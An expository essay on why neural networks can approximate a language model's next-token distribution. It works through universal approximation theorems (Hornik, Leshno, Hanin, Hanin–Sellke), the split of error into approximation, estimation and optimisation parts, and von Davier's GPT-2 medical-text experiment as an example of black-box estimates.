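# Neural networks as universal function approximators, and the cost of black-box estimates in language modelling

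## Language models as estimates of an unknown function

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and the full list of probabilities is called the next-token distribution. After "the cat", a model of English should give "sat" a fairly high probability and "of" a very low one. A chatbot writes its whole answer by repeatedly drawing one token from the distribution, adding it to the text and running the function again.

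Today's language models are neural networks, formulas with millions or billions of adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets using existing text. The universal approximation theorems show that a large enough network can approximate any function in a broad class as closely as one likes. People often cite these theorems as the reason for using networks to predict text. The drawback is that nobody can readily describe the resulting function, even with access to every number in it.

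### The target function

A language model approximates a target function. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) describes this target as a "true" distribution, which gives the actual probability that each token comes next in each context. These probabilities are defined only relative to a source of text, such as the web pages of a particular month, so a different source has a different target function.

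Nobody can write down the function that a language model estimates. Engineers usually start from a specification, a precise statement of what must go in and what must come out. *Language Models*, a guide for lay readers (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023), gives the example of building a power plant. Even a program that sorts names alphabetically needs a specification, since somebody has to decide how to sort the apostrophe in "O'Donnell". For translation or conversation, the list of such decisions has no obvious end, so researchers instead use a collection of example inputs paired with desirable outputs, and a method for scoring how well a system's outputs match. The examples for next-token prediction need almost no labelling, because every position in an existing text already pairs a context with the token that followed it.

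The training examples are still only a sample. In the lecture notes *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation*, Cho (2015) treats language tasks throughout as the approximation of an unknown function. He insists that the fit to text not used in training matters, and that a close fit to the training examples does not matter in itself.

### Why a table fails

The most literal way to store the target function is a table with one row for each context, one column for each possible next word, and a probability in every cell. Matthias von Davier (2019) calculated the size of this table in *Training Optimus Prime, M.D.* If the vocabulary has S words and the context is the last L words, there are S^L possible contexts. Each row has S − 1 free entries because its probabilities must add up to 1, so the table has (S − 1) × S^L free probabilities. With a vocabulary of only 100 words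 and contexts of three words, that is 99 × 1,000,000, or 99 million.

Real vocabularies are far larger. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind described in 2022, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. That vocabulary allows about 33 trillion three-token contexts, so the table would need roughly 10^18 probabilities. DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 1.4 trillion tokens, so even if no three-token context had repeated, more than 95 per cent of the rows would have had no example. Many of those rows are gibberish that no one would type, and a table could safely leave them blank. But as contexts grow longer than three tokens, sensible ones stop repeating too. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) describes trillions of training tokens as minuscule compared with the space of possible prefixes.

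So the main problem is too little evidence, which more storage would not fix. An n-gram model, which estimates the next token from counts of short token sequences in a corpus, reduces this problem by keeping the context short. A bare table also treats each row separately, so the counts for "the cat sat" do not improve the row for "the dog sat". A neural network computes every row from the same parameters, so an example of one context changes the predictions for others.

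### What a feedforward network computes

According to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024), the word "neural" comes from a simplified model of the brain cell that McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943, but modern language processing no longer draws on the biology.

The basic part is a unit. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Units that read the same inputs side by side form a layer, and the next layer reads their outputs. In a feedforward network numbers travel only forwards, from input to output. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, write the whole thing as one composition:

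φ(x) = A_{L−1} ρ( … ρ(A_1 ρ(A_0 x + b_0) + b_1) … ) + b_{L−1}

Here each A is a table of weights, each b is a list of biases, ρ is the activation function, and L is the depth, or number of layers. The width is the number of units in the largest layer between input and output. Without the activation function, each layer would only take weighted sums of weighted sums, and the entire stack would be equivalent to a single layer.

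A small case shows all the steps. Suppose a model reads two words of context and knows three possible next words, "sat", "ran" and "of". It represents each context word by one number: 1 for "the" and 2 for "cat". (Real models use long lists of numbers per token.) The hidden layer has two ReLU units:

- h₁ = ReLU(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.5) = ReLU(1) = 1
- h₂ = ReLU(1 × 1 − 1 × 2) = ReLU(−1) = 0

The output layer turns h₁ and h₂ into one score per word, with no activation function. Let the scores be 2h₁ + h₂ for "sat", h₁ − h₂ for "ran" and 3h₂ for "of", which gives 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, so the probabilities are all positive and add up to 1.

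| Next word | Score | e^score | Probability | Loss if this word comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sat | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.408 |
| ran | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 1.408 |
| of | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 2.408 |

The last column is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. It is near zero when the model was confident and right, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Over a text of T tokens, the loss is the average of these values. Training changes the network's 15 weights and biases (several of which are zero) to lower this average. The usual method is gradient descent, which computes how a tiny change in each weight would alter the loss, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats.

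Even a perfect model would have a loss above zero, because text is not fully predictable. Suppose the true probabilities after "the cat" were 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The network above would have an average loss of 0.808 on this context, while a model that gave the true probabilities would have 0.802. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the general rule that cross-entropy is the sum of an irreducible part, which is a property of the text, and a reducible part, which is zero only when the model's distribution equals the true one. In this example the reducible part is the difference between the two losses, about 0.006.

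With real text, only the sum of the irreducible loss and the model's excess loss can be measured. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, an openly available model, on web pages from August 2026 and measured a loss of 0.334 per byte, the lowest of the models they compared. By extrapolating from other models, they estimated the irreducible loss at 0.317, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. The top of that range is DeepSeek's own loss, since the irreducible loss cannot be higher than a loss some model has already reached. The possible improvement could therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to a fifth of DeepSeek's loss. Estimates for program code are even less certain. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, one standard formula fitted to the losses gave a substantial irreducible loss, and another gave one close to zero.

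### An estimate in exchange for knowledge of the form

Von Davier was working on a practical problem rather than the theory of networks. He worked for the National Board of Medical Examiners in the United States, where experts write exam questions at considerable expense, and he wanted software to draft them. He took the 345-million-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2 and trained it further on about 800,000 open-access medical articles. This took six days on a workstation with two gaming graphics cards.

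He explained that a network is useful here because, if suitably designed, it can estimate a function that is otherwise hard to calculate or specify. However, the user knows the form of that function only vaguely, because networks are black boxes and it is hard to see how they arrive at the approximation.

After two days of retraining, von Davier gave the model the opening of a case about a 52-year-old man who arrives at the emergency room with chest pain and a headache. In one continuation, the man's blood pressure was 143/99, described as normal, and his symptoms included abdominal pain during pregnancy and childbirth. Von Davier did not offer such texts as finished questions, but he thought that human writers could edit them or take ideas from them. The model was a black box, though not because its contents were secret. He had all 345 million parameters on his own machine, but reading through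 them would not have told him why the model had included pregnancy.

Von Davier cites two theorems, by Hornik (1991) and Hanin (2017), for the claim that neural networks are universal approximators. He cites nothing for the claim that the resulting estimates are black boxes, which he treats as common knowledge. The theorems fit his case a little loosely, because they concern feedforward networks, whereas GPT-2 is a transformer, in which attention layers move information between positions in the text. They also establish only that, for every target function in a stated class and every tolerance, some network in a family comes within that tolerance. Von Davier's estimate is one particular network, and its fixed design, finite set of training articles and few days of computing can each make it a less accurate approximation of the target.

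In his notes, Cho equates understanding language with working out the internal mechanism of the function. He asks both how to approximate the function and how to find out how it works. Fitting a network to examples addresses the first question, but it leaves the mechanism about as obscure as before and adds a second unexplained function, the one the network computes.

### Three sources of error

A trained network can fall short of the best possible predictor for three reasons. The standard way of separating them comes from *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007), which compares four functions: (1) the best predictor of any kind; (2) the best predictor in the chosen family, such as all networks of a certain design and size; (3) the member of that family with the lowest loss on the training examples; and (4) the function that the training procedure returns. The total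 shortfall is the sum of the three gaps between each function and the next.

Approximation error is the gap between the best predictor of any kind and the best predictor in the family. The 15-parameter network above has only two hidden units, so for most targets over long contexts, no setting of its weights would give a good approximation.

Estimation error arises because the loss on a finite sample only estimates the loss on all text from the source. The member of the family that fits the sample best may do so partly because of chance features of that sample. In the classical account, a larger family has a smaller approximation error but a larger estimation error, so a builder has to balance the two. This account suggests, but does not prove, that some networks in practical use have too many parameters for learning to be possible. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024)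 makes this distinction and points to signs that very large networks need not generalise badly.

Optimisation error is the error that remains because training stops short of the lowest training loss. Bottou and Bousquet showed that accepting some of this error can be worthwhile when computing time is the bottleneck and examples are plentiful, because a crude method that processes more examples can produce a better predictor than a precise method that processes fewer. In their analysis, stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each randomly chosen example, was among the worst methods for minimising training loss but among the best for learning to predict new examples. They proved this for much simpler functions than neural networks, but language models are trained under similar conditions, with more text available than there is time to process.

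Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the work that introduced Chinchilla, applied a similar division to transformers. Their models saw most of the training text only about once, so they merged estimation and optimisation into one term that shrinks with the number D of training tokens. A separate term shrinks with the number N of parameters. Their fitted formula for the loss per token was

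L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For a model of Chinchilla's size and training set, the formula gives an irreducible loss of 1.69, plus about 0.08 from limited size and about 0.16 from limited data and training. By these figures, more of the avoidable loss came from limited data and training than from approximation error. The split is somewhat uncertain because Hoffmann and colleagues inferred it from the losses of trained networks, and nobody has the best possible 70-billion-parameter transformer to compare them with.

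Jiao and colleagues class the classical universal approximation theorems as results about approximation error alone. They call them qualitative because the theorems establish that this error can be made arbitrarily small but don't give the rate at which it falls as the network grows. For von Davier's patient, such a theorem could show at most that some network, of unstated size, gives the pregnancy a suitably tiny probability. Whether 800,000 articles are enough to identify that network is a question of estimation error, and whether two days of training come close to it is a question of optimisation error. Even removing all three errors would not have given von Davier a model that writes exam questions. He retrained the model on journal articles, so the target function was their next-token distribution, and a perfect copy of it would continue his case the way a journal article would.

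## Why one hidden layer is enough: Hornik's theorem

### A network for x²

For a simple function, such as x² on inputs from 0 to 1, it is easy to write down an approximating network by hand. The output of a ReLU unit is flat at zero and then rises in a straight line, so the graph of a weighted sum of several units is a line that bends wherever one of them switches on. Such a sum approximates x² if we divide the interval into N equal pieces and join the points of the curve at the ends of each piece with a straight line.

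The mark at x = k/N has height (k/N)². The line from that mark to the next has slope (2k + 1)/N, so the first slope is 1/N and each later piece is steeper than the one before it by 2/N. One unit provides the first slope, and N − 1 further units each provide one increase:

f(x) = (1/N) ReLU(x) + (2/N) [ReLU(x − 1/N) + ReLU(x − 2/N) + … + ReLU(x − (N−1)/N)]

Between the marks, the line runs slightly above the curve. On the piece from k/N to (k+1)/N, the gap is

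f(x) − x² = (x − k/N) × ((k+1)/N − x)

This is zero at both ends of the piece and largest in the middle, where each factor equals 1/(2N). The uniform error, the largest gap anywhere on the interval, is therefore 1/(4N²). Two units give an error of 0.0625, and 50 units give 0.0001. The average gap over the interval is a little smaller, at 1/(6N²), or about 0.00007 with 50 units.

The same idea works for any continuous function of one input. *Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025), a set of lecture notes from the University of British Columbia, gives a version with step units, which output 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. If the target never changes faster than M per unit of input, then M/ε step units, rounded up, give a uniform error of at most ε. The slope of x² reaches 2 at the end of the interval, so this construction needs 20,000 step units to match the accuracy of 50 ReLU units.

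With several inputs, the construction becomes much harder. A unit's output depends only on a weighted sum of its inputs, so it does not change in any direction that leaves the sum the same. With two inputs, the graph of a step unit is a cliff that runs across the whole plane. Raising the output over just one small square would require other units to cancel the effect of each cliff everywhere else. Sutherland describes a way around this with a second hidden layer, but it controls only the average error, and the number of units grows exponentially with the number of inputs. It is not obvious from these constructions that one hidden layer is enough.

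### Hornik's two theorems

Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, proved that one hidden layer is enough under very weak conditions on the activation function. He considered networks of the form

h(x) = β₁ψ(a₁·x − θ₁) + β₂ψ(a₂·x − θ₂) + … + βₙψ(aₙ·x − θₙ)

Here x is a list of k input numbers, and ψ (psi) is the activation function. For hidden unit i, aᵢ·x is the weighted sum of the inputs, θᵢ is a threshold (the bias with its sign reversed), and βᵢ is the unit's output weight. The number of hidden units, n, can be as large as we like. In the network for x², k is 1, every aᵢ is 1, and the thresholds are 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on. The first output weight is 1/N and the rest are 2/N.

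**Theorem 1 (average error).** Suppose that ψ is bounded, meaning that all its outputs lie between two fixed numbers, and that it is not constant. Let μ be any finite measure on the inputs and p any number from 1 upwards. Then for every function f for which ∫|f(x)|ᵖ dμ(x) is finite, and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a network h with

(∫ |f(x) − h(x)|ᵖ dμ(x))^(1/p) < ε

**Theorem 2 (uniform error).** Suppose that ψ is continuous, bounded and nonconstant, and let X be any compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs. Then for every continuous function f on X and every ε > 0, there is a network h with |f(x) − h(x)| < ε for every x in X.

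The measure μ, which Hornik calls the input environment, describes how often each kind of input occurs. If the total weight of μ is 1, the formula gives the average size of the gap for p = 1 and the square root of the mean squared error for p = 2. An average can be small despite large errors on rare inputs. If a network is wrong by 0.5 on one input in a million and exact on the rest, its average error is 0.0000005. Likewise, a language model with a tiny average error could give very wrong probabilities after unusual texts. Theorem 2 rules out such large errors on the set X, but only for continuous targets.

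In both theorems, the network depends on the target function and the tolerance ε. No single network approximates every target function, and a smaller ε may require a different network with more units.

ReLU is unbounded, so neither theorem applies to it directly. But two ReLU units can make a bounded function:

ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1)

The ramp function ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) is 0 when t is negative, t between 0 and 1, and 1 when t is greater than 1. It is continuous, bounded and nonconstant, so both theorems apply to networks built from it. Each ramp unit is a pair of ReLU units with the same input weights, thresholds 1 apart and opposite output weights, so any network of n ramps is a network of 2n ReLU units. Hornik makes this argument for any unbounded activation function whose networks include a bounded, nonconstant function.

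The argument fails for polynomials. If ψ(t) = t², every network computes a polynomial of degree at most 2 in its inputs, however many units it has, and no such polynomial can closely follow a curve with many bends. Scanned copies of Hornik's article misprint "bounded" as "unbounded" in Theorem 1, which would make the theorem cover t² and therefore be false. His abstract and introduction both have "bounded", and the proof depends on it.

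### How the proof works

Hornik's proof is by contradiction and follows a method from Cybenko's *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1989). The sum of two networks is again a network, because a single hidden layer can hold the units of both. Suppose that all these networks stayed at least some fixed distance from a certain function. The Hahn-Banach theorem, a standard result about spaces of functions, then guarantees that there is a test that assigns a number to every function, giving zero for every network and a nonzero number for the function that the networks miss.

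Other standard theorems show that the test can be written as ∫ f(x) dσ(x), where σ is a signed measure, meaning a spread of positive and negative weights over the inputs. The integral multiplies the value of the function f at each input by the weight there and adds up the results.

Such a test is easy to find when the activation function is poorly chosen. If ψ(t) = t, every network with one input computes a straight line. Weights of 1, −2 and 1 on the inputs 0, 1/2 and 1 give the test f(0) − 2f(1/2) + f(1), which is zero for every straight line. For x² it is 0 − 0.5 + 1 = 0.5. An error of at most ε at each of the three inputs can change the result by at most 4ε, so these networks must miss x² by at least 1/8 at one or more of these inputs. A ReLU unit with threshold 1/2 gives 0 − 0 + 0.5 = 0.5, so this test does not rule out ReLU networks.

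Hornik had to show that when ψ is bounded and nonconstant, every possible test fails in this way. A test that gives zero for every network also gives zero for every single hidden unit:

∫ ψ(a·x − θ) dσ(x) = 0 for every a and every θ

Cybenko calls an activation function discriminatory if the only signed measure that satisfies this equation is zero everywhere. He proved that sigmoidal functions, which approach 0 far to the left and 1 far to the right, are discriminatory. The S-shaped functions common in networks at the time are examples. Multiplying the weights and threshold of a sigmoidal unit by a huge number turns it almost into a step, with 0 on one side of a flat boundary and 1 on the other. By the equation, the positive and negative parts of σ must then cancel on each side of every flat boundary. Sums of steps with parallel boundaries can approximate any wave that varies in only one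 direction, so the integral of σ against every sine and cosine wave must also be zero. These integrals make up the Fourier transform of σ, and a signed measure whose Fourier transform is zero must itself be zero.

A bounded, nonconstant function may never approach a limit (sine doesn't), so Hornik needed another way to reach the same conclusion. He projected σ onto one direction at a time to get a signed measure on a line, then smoothed it into an ordinary function g. The equation implies that the integral of ψ times g is zero, and stays zero however one shifts or stretches g. If g were not zero, sums of its shifted and stretched copies could approximate every integrable function whose integral is zero, so the product of ψ with each of these functions would also integrate to zero.

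One such function is 1 on some interval, −1 on another interval of the same length, and 0 elsewhere. For the product to integrate to zero, ψ must have the same average on both intervals. Since this would hold for any two intervals of equal length, ψ would have to be constant, which the theorem excludes. So g is zero for every direction, and therefore σ is zero. This contradicts the nonzero σ that Hahn-Banach guaranteed, so the networks can approximate every function in the space.

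### Why the proof gives no weights

The proof never produces a value for any aᵢ, θᵢ or βᵢ. The target function appears only in the assumption that the networks cannot approximate it, and the rest of the argument is about ψ and σ. The proof also doesn't show whether a tolerance of 0.01 takes ten units or ten billion. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026) explain in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* that results of this kind guarantee that an approximating network exists but do not determine how many units it needs.

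Cybenko mentions two more constructive proofs from about the same time, one by Carroll and Dickinson and one by Jones. But a construction of this kind would not be much help with language. Building the network for x² requires the exact height of the curve at N + 1 chosen points. For text, we have only samples from the target, so we have to estimate the weights by training.

The x² network is also easy to interpret, unlike a trained language model. Its thresholds are the points where the line bends, and its output weights are the changes in slope. A network with one hidden layer is therefore not necessarily a black box. We can interpret this one because someone worked out each weight from a known target.

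### Other proofs and a sharper condition

In 1989, three groups used different techniques to prove that one hidden layer is enough. Cybenko's proof covers continuous sigmoidal functions, and Funahashi's covers those that also never decrease. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White cover what they call squashing functions, which rise from 0 to 1 without decreasing and may have jumps.

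Hornik and colleagues relied on the Stone-Weierstrass theorem, which concerns families of continuous functions on a compact set. Such a family can uniformly approximate every continuous function on the set if it meets three conditions: sums, constant multiples and products of members stay in the family; for any two different inputs, some member has different values at them; and at every input, some member is not zero. Ordinary networks do not meet the condition on products, because the product of two hidden units is not usually a sum of hidden units.

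To get round this, Hornik and colleagues first allowed networks to multiply the outputs of their units, so that the theorem applied. They then used cosine as the activation function, because an identity from trigonometry turns products of cosines back into sums:

cos A × cos B = ½ cos(A + B) + ½ cos(A − B)

This removed the multiplications. Finally, they replaced each cosine with a sum of squashing units that closely approximates it over the required range. This proof is more constructive than Hornik's later one, since it first approximates the target with a sum of cosines and then builds each cosine out of units.

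They also proved that a network with n hidden units can exactly match any n values at n different inputs, whatever the length of the inputs. They chose a direction along which all n inputs lie at different positions, and numbered the inputs in that order. The first unit has a constant output and supplies the value at the first input. Each later unit switches from 0 to 1 between one input and the next, and its output weight is the difference between the values at those two inputs, so the weighted outputs add up to the right value at every input.

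This method can store a table of next-word probabilities, but it saves no space. The previous section's example had a vocabulary of 100 words and contexts of three words, which makes a million contexts. If each context is written as a different list of numbers, a million hidden units can give any desired scores for all of them. Each unit needs 100 output weights, one for each possible next word, so the network needs 100 million, slightly more than the 99 million free probabilities in the table. The same construction would fit random scores just as well, so an exact fit to known contexts is no evidence that the network will predict well for a new one.

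In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) found the exact condition on the activation function. It can be unbounded and have jumps, as long as it is piecewise continuous and bounded on every bounded interval. Networks with one hidden layer can then approximate every continuous function on every compact set if and only if the activation function is not a polynomial, a condition that ReLU meets. According to Mukherjee and Talukdar, the survey by Pinkus (1999), *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks*, traces the result to work by the mathematician Schwartz in the 1940s.

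The main idea of their proof is to make powers of x out of small differences between units. If ψ is smooth, then

[ψ(θ + hx) − 2ψ(θ) + ψ(θ − hx)] / h²

is a network of three units, and as h shrinks it approaches x² times the second derivative of ψ at θ. With the exponential function as ψ, θ = 0 and h = 0.03, this network stays within 0.000075 of x² on the whole interval from 0 to 1. It is slightly more accurate than the network of 50 ReLU units, but its output weights are about 1,111, −2,222 and 1,111, and its accuracy depends on large numbers almost cancelling. Higher-order differences give x³, x⁴ and so on. If ψ is not a polynomial, each of its derivatives is nonzero somewhere, so every power of x is available. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval, and therefore so can these networks. Leshno and colleagues then extended the argument to several inputs and to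 activation functions that are not smooth.

The thresholds are essential. Leshno and colleagues give the example of units computing sin(wx) with no threshold. Every such unit, and every sum of them, has opposite values at x and −x, so no sum can approximate cos(x) on the interval from −1 to 1. In terms of Hornik's proof, the test f(1) + f(−1) gives zero for every such unit but about 1.08 for the cosine. Adding a threshold solves the problem, because sin(x + π/2) equals cos(x).

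The number of units can be a misleading measure of complexity. Leshno and colleagues remark that, with a certain continuous activation function, a single unit can approximate any continuous function of one input on any interval. That activation function would have to contain a stretched or squeezed copy of something close to every possible curve. All the complexity would then be in the activation function and the exact values of the weights.

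### What happens without the conditions

The restriction to compact sets in Theorem 2 is essential. At x = 10, the network of 50 ReLU units above gives 18.82 instead of 100, because it continues in a straight line after its last bend. More units would not solve this, because every finite ReLU network with one input is straight beyond its last bend, while x² keeps getting steeper. A network of bounded units also fails for large x, because its output is bounded. Theorem 1 allows inputs of any size, but only because the total weight of μ is finite, so very large inputs must be rare enough to have little effect on the average.

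Having enough units is also necessary. A network of 50 ReLU units with one input has at most 50 bends, and so at most 51 straight pieces. On the interval from 0 to 1, at least one piece must have length 1/51 or more. The earlier test showed that a straight line misses x² by at least 1/8 somewhere on an interval of length 1. On an interval of length s, it misses by at least s²/8. So no choice of weights can bring the uniform error below about 0.00005, half the error of the network built by hand.

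Hornik gave a counterexample on a set of inputs that is bounded but not closed. His function equals 0 for inputs between −1 and 0, and 1 for inputs between 0 and 1. It is undefined at 0, so it is continuous wherever it is defined. But a network with a continuous activation function is also continuous at 0, so its uniform error on this function cannot be less than 1/2. With a smaller error, the network would have to be below 1/2 by some fixed margin just to the left of 0 and above 1/2 by the same margin just to the right, which would require a jump. Defining the function at −1, 0 and 1 as well makes the set of inputs compact, but the target then has a jump and the uniform error still cannot fall below 1/2. This is why Theorem 2 requires a continuous target. The average error can still be as small as one likes. For example, two ReLU units can make a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0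 and x = 0.01, and its average gap from the step is 0.0025.

Functions that sort inputs into categories have jumps of this kind at the borders. Cybenko proved that a network can sort all inputs correctly except for a set whose volume is as small as desired. For a single closed region, he also proved that the mistakes can be kept within any chosen distance of its edge. These results use continuous activation functions. In 1991, Hornik asked whether Theorem 2 could drop the continuity requirement, which he called an open and challenging problem, and Leshno and colleagues offered their theorem as an answer.

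A language model with a limited context length has only finitely many possible contexts, and some continuous function always passes through any finite set of separate points. The difficulty is the number of points, not the continuity of the target.

### What the theorems imply about failures

Hornik and colleagues concluded from their 1989 results that "any lack of success in applications must arise from inadequate learning", too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target.

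These causes roughly match the sources of error in the previous section. Too few units cause approximation error, and inadequate learning covers estimation and optimisation error. The third cause is less straightforward for text. The context does not determine the next word, but it does determine the next-token distribution, which is the model's actual target, so randomness in the text does not prevent a close approximation of it.

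The list is also incomplete, since it assumes that the user has chosen the right target and inputs. The x² network has enough units and ideal weights for its interval, and x² is deterministic, yet the network fails at x = 10, outside that interval. Von Davier's medical model had the wrong target, journal articles instead of exam questions. The claim is also little help in finding a fault, because one can blame almost any failure on inadequate learning and the theorems offer no way to check.

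Hornik and colleagues also argued that the successes of networks reflected their general ability to approximate and were not just flukes. Universality alone is weak support for this, because polynomials of unlimited degree are universal too. Sutherland points out that decision trees, which sort inputs by asking yes-or-no questions, can also do "anything" in this sense, though people say so less often. In the same notes, Sutherland considers a function that predicts the next bit of a very smart person's reply to any text of up to 128,000 bytes. Some neural network can approximate this function, but it would be very large, and a very large decision tree could do it too.

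## Depth in place of width: Hanin's theorem and the size of the network

Hornik's theorem puts no limit on the width of the hidden layer. Hanin (2017), in *Universal Function Approximation by Deep Neural Nets with Bounded Width*, the other work von Davier cites, limited the width and let the depth grow instead. He considered ReLU networks whose inputs are d numbers between 0 and 1. He proved that layers of d + 2 units are enough to approximate every continuous function of these inputs to within any uniform error, provided the network can have as many layers as it needs. For convex functions, whose graphs never rise above the straight line between any two of their points, d + 1 units are enough.

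With ten inputs, then, no layer needs more than 12 units, but some target functions require an extremely large number of layers.

Hanin's networks end with a ReLU, so they cannot output negative numbers, and he states his results for nonnegative targets. This restriction is minor, because one can add a constant to any target and subtract it from the output.

### One affine function at a time

An affine function is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Its graph is a straight line with one input and a flat plane with two. The largest of several affine functions is always convex, and with enough of them this maximum can come as close as one likes to any continuous convex function on the cube. Hanin computes the maximum step by step, using the identity

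max(T, L) = L + ReLU(T − L)

Here T is the largest value so far and L is the next affine function. If T is larger, the ReLU returns T − L, and adding L gives T. If L is larger, the ReLU returns zero, so the sum is L.

One unit in each layer stores the running maximum. Another d units copy the original inputs forward, because later layers use them to compute the next L. The inputs are never negative, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. The total width is d + 1, and the depth is the number of affine functions.

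When two straight pieces approximate x², they lie on the lines x/2 and 3x/2 − 1/2. At x = 0.8, the lines have values 0.4 and 0.7. The running maximum starts at 0.4, the next layer computes ReLU(0.4 − 0.7) = 0, and adding 0.7 gives 0.7, compared with the true value of 0.64. In the same way, 50 layers of two units can compute exactly the same function as the single layer of 50 units in the previous section, but they use twice as many units in total.

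Most continuous functions are not convex, and for these Hanin has two constructions. One converts a network with a single hidden layer into a deep, narrow network. In each new layer, one unit computes one of the original hidden units, another adds up the weighted outputs so far, and d units copy the inputs. A large constant keeps the running total positive so that the ReLU does not set it to zero. A network with n hidden units in one layer becomes a network with n + 2 layers of d + 2 units. This proves the result for continuous functions, but it relies on the classical theorems to supply the original network, and they don't give n.

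To calculate the depth, Hanin uses a slightly wider network, with d + 3 units per layer. He replaces the target with a function made of affine pieces, written as g − h, where g and h are convex. In each layer, d units copy the inputs and two units compute running maxima. The remaining unit stores g while the network computes h, and the output layer subtracts h from g. If g is the maximum of N affine functions and h is the maximum of M, the depth is 2(M + N).

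### How deep the network has to be

The network's depth depends on how many flat pieces the approximation needs. Hanin divides the cube into small cubes with sides of length δ, and each small cube into d! simplices, which are triangles when d = 2 and tetrahedra when d = 3. The approximation matches the target at the corners of each simplex and is affine in between. If the target changes by at most ε within a simplex, the error there is at most ε. There are d!/δ^d simplices, and the network uses two layers for each, so its depth is 2·d!/δ^d.

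Hanin prints this formula as

depth = 2·d!/ω(ε)^d

where ω(ε), the modulus of continuity, is the most that the target can change when the input moves by at most ε. The proof seems to need the inverse of this function, which is the distance that the input can move before the target changes by more than ε. As printed, the formula gives steeper targets fewer layers. Consider a zigzag on the interval from 0 to 1 that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back a hundred times. For ε = 0.1, ω(ε) is 1, so the formula allows only two layers of four units. Such a network has at most 50 straight pieces, even counting the bends from the final ReLU, and the zigzag needs 200. The journal version of *Universal Function Approximation by Deep Neural Nets with Bounded Width* (2019) has the same formula.

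The problem disappears for a target with Lipschitz constant 1, whose output never changes by more than the distance the input moves. If the target changes that fast somewhere, ω(ε) = ε and the inverse is also ε, so both readings give 2·d!/ε^d. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives 20 layers with one input, 400 with two, 12,000 with three and about 7 × 10^16 with ten. The version of GPT-2 that von Davier used has 24 layers.

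These figures are rough because the proof has two smaller gaps. The corners of a simplex can be √d times as far apart as the side length of the small cube, and g and h may need more affine functions than there are simplices. Using smaller pieces corrects for the distance when d is large, and allowing g and h one affine function each per simplex doubles the depth. These changes give at most 800 layers for two inputs and about 10^19 for ten.

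For convex targets, the bound on the number of layers grows more slowly as the allowed error ε shrinks, but it isn't always smaller than the general bound. Hanin uses a result from work on regression that k affine functions can approximate a convex target with Lipschitz constant L to within an error of at most 72·L·d^(3/2)/k^(2/d). With ten inputs (d = 10), halving the error then takes 32 times as many layers, compared with 1,024 times as many for a general target. But the constant is so large that for ε = 0.1 and L = 1, the convex bound is about 6 × 10^21 layers, which is worse than the general one. The convex bound is better only when ε is below about 0.01.

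### The minimum width

Hanin's theorem leaves open whether d + 2 is the smallest possible width. Hanin and Sellke (2017), in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width*, proved that the minimum for networks with one output is d + 1. Their construction mixes maxima with minima, so a single running value is enough even when the target is not convex. It starts with a constant accurate on a small ball of inputs, then extends the accurate region outwards, using one maximum and one minimum for each small piece. The paper correctly states the depth in terms of the inverse modulus, a distance δ, and the depth grows as (C/δ)^(d + 1) for a constant C.

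To show that d units are too few, they use a bowl:

f(x) = (x₁ − ½)² + (x₂ − ½)² + … + (x_d − ½)²

The bowl has height 0 at the centre of the cube and height 1/4 on the largest sphere that fits inside it. In a ReLU network of width d, the inputs for which every unit is positive form a convex region where the network is affine. Outside this region, at least one ReLU outputs zero and flattens a direction, and every input lies in an unbounded connected set on which the network's output is constant.

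The bowl has height 1/8 on a smaller sphere. If the affine region contains this whole sphere, the network's output at the centre must lie between its outputs on the sphere, although the bowl is lower at the centre. If some point of the sphere is outside the region, the output is constant along a set connecting that point to the outer sphere, where the bowl is 1/8 higher. In both cases, the error is at least 1/16 somewhere, however deep the network is. Adding one unit to each layer removes this limit.

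Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, reached the same minimum with a different example. They asked whether a network could tell which of two interlocked rings in three-dimensional space a point belongs to. To classify every point correctly, the network must unlink the rings so that a flat boundary can separate them at the last hidden layer. A layer of width 3 can turn, stretch or shift the space, which keeps the rings linked, or flatten it, which makes them intersect. ReLU can push points together but cannot pass one ring through the other, and the same is true of every continuous activation function that only rises or only falls. A network of width 3 therefore cannot separate the rings, however many layers it has.

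Both results require a plain feedforward network. Hanin and Sellke note that a width of 1 is enough with skip connections, which let a layer read the outputs of layers further back. Ren and Lim explain that a skip connection unlinks the rings by letting the network compute |x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x), which folds the space in half. They found that attention layers and activation functions that both rise and fall can do the same. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, pairs of categories with stronger estimated linking tended to be harder for the designs that cannot fold.

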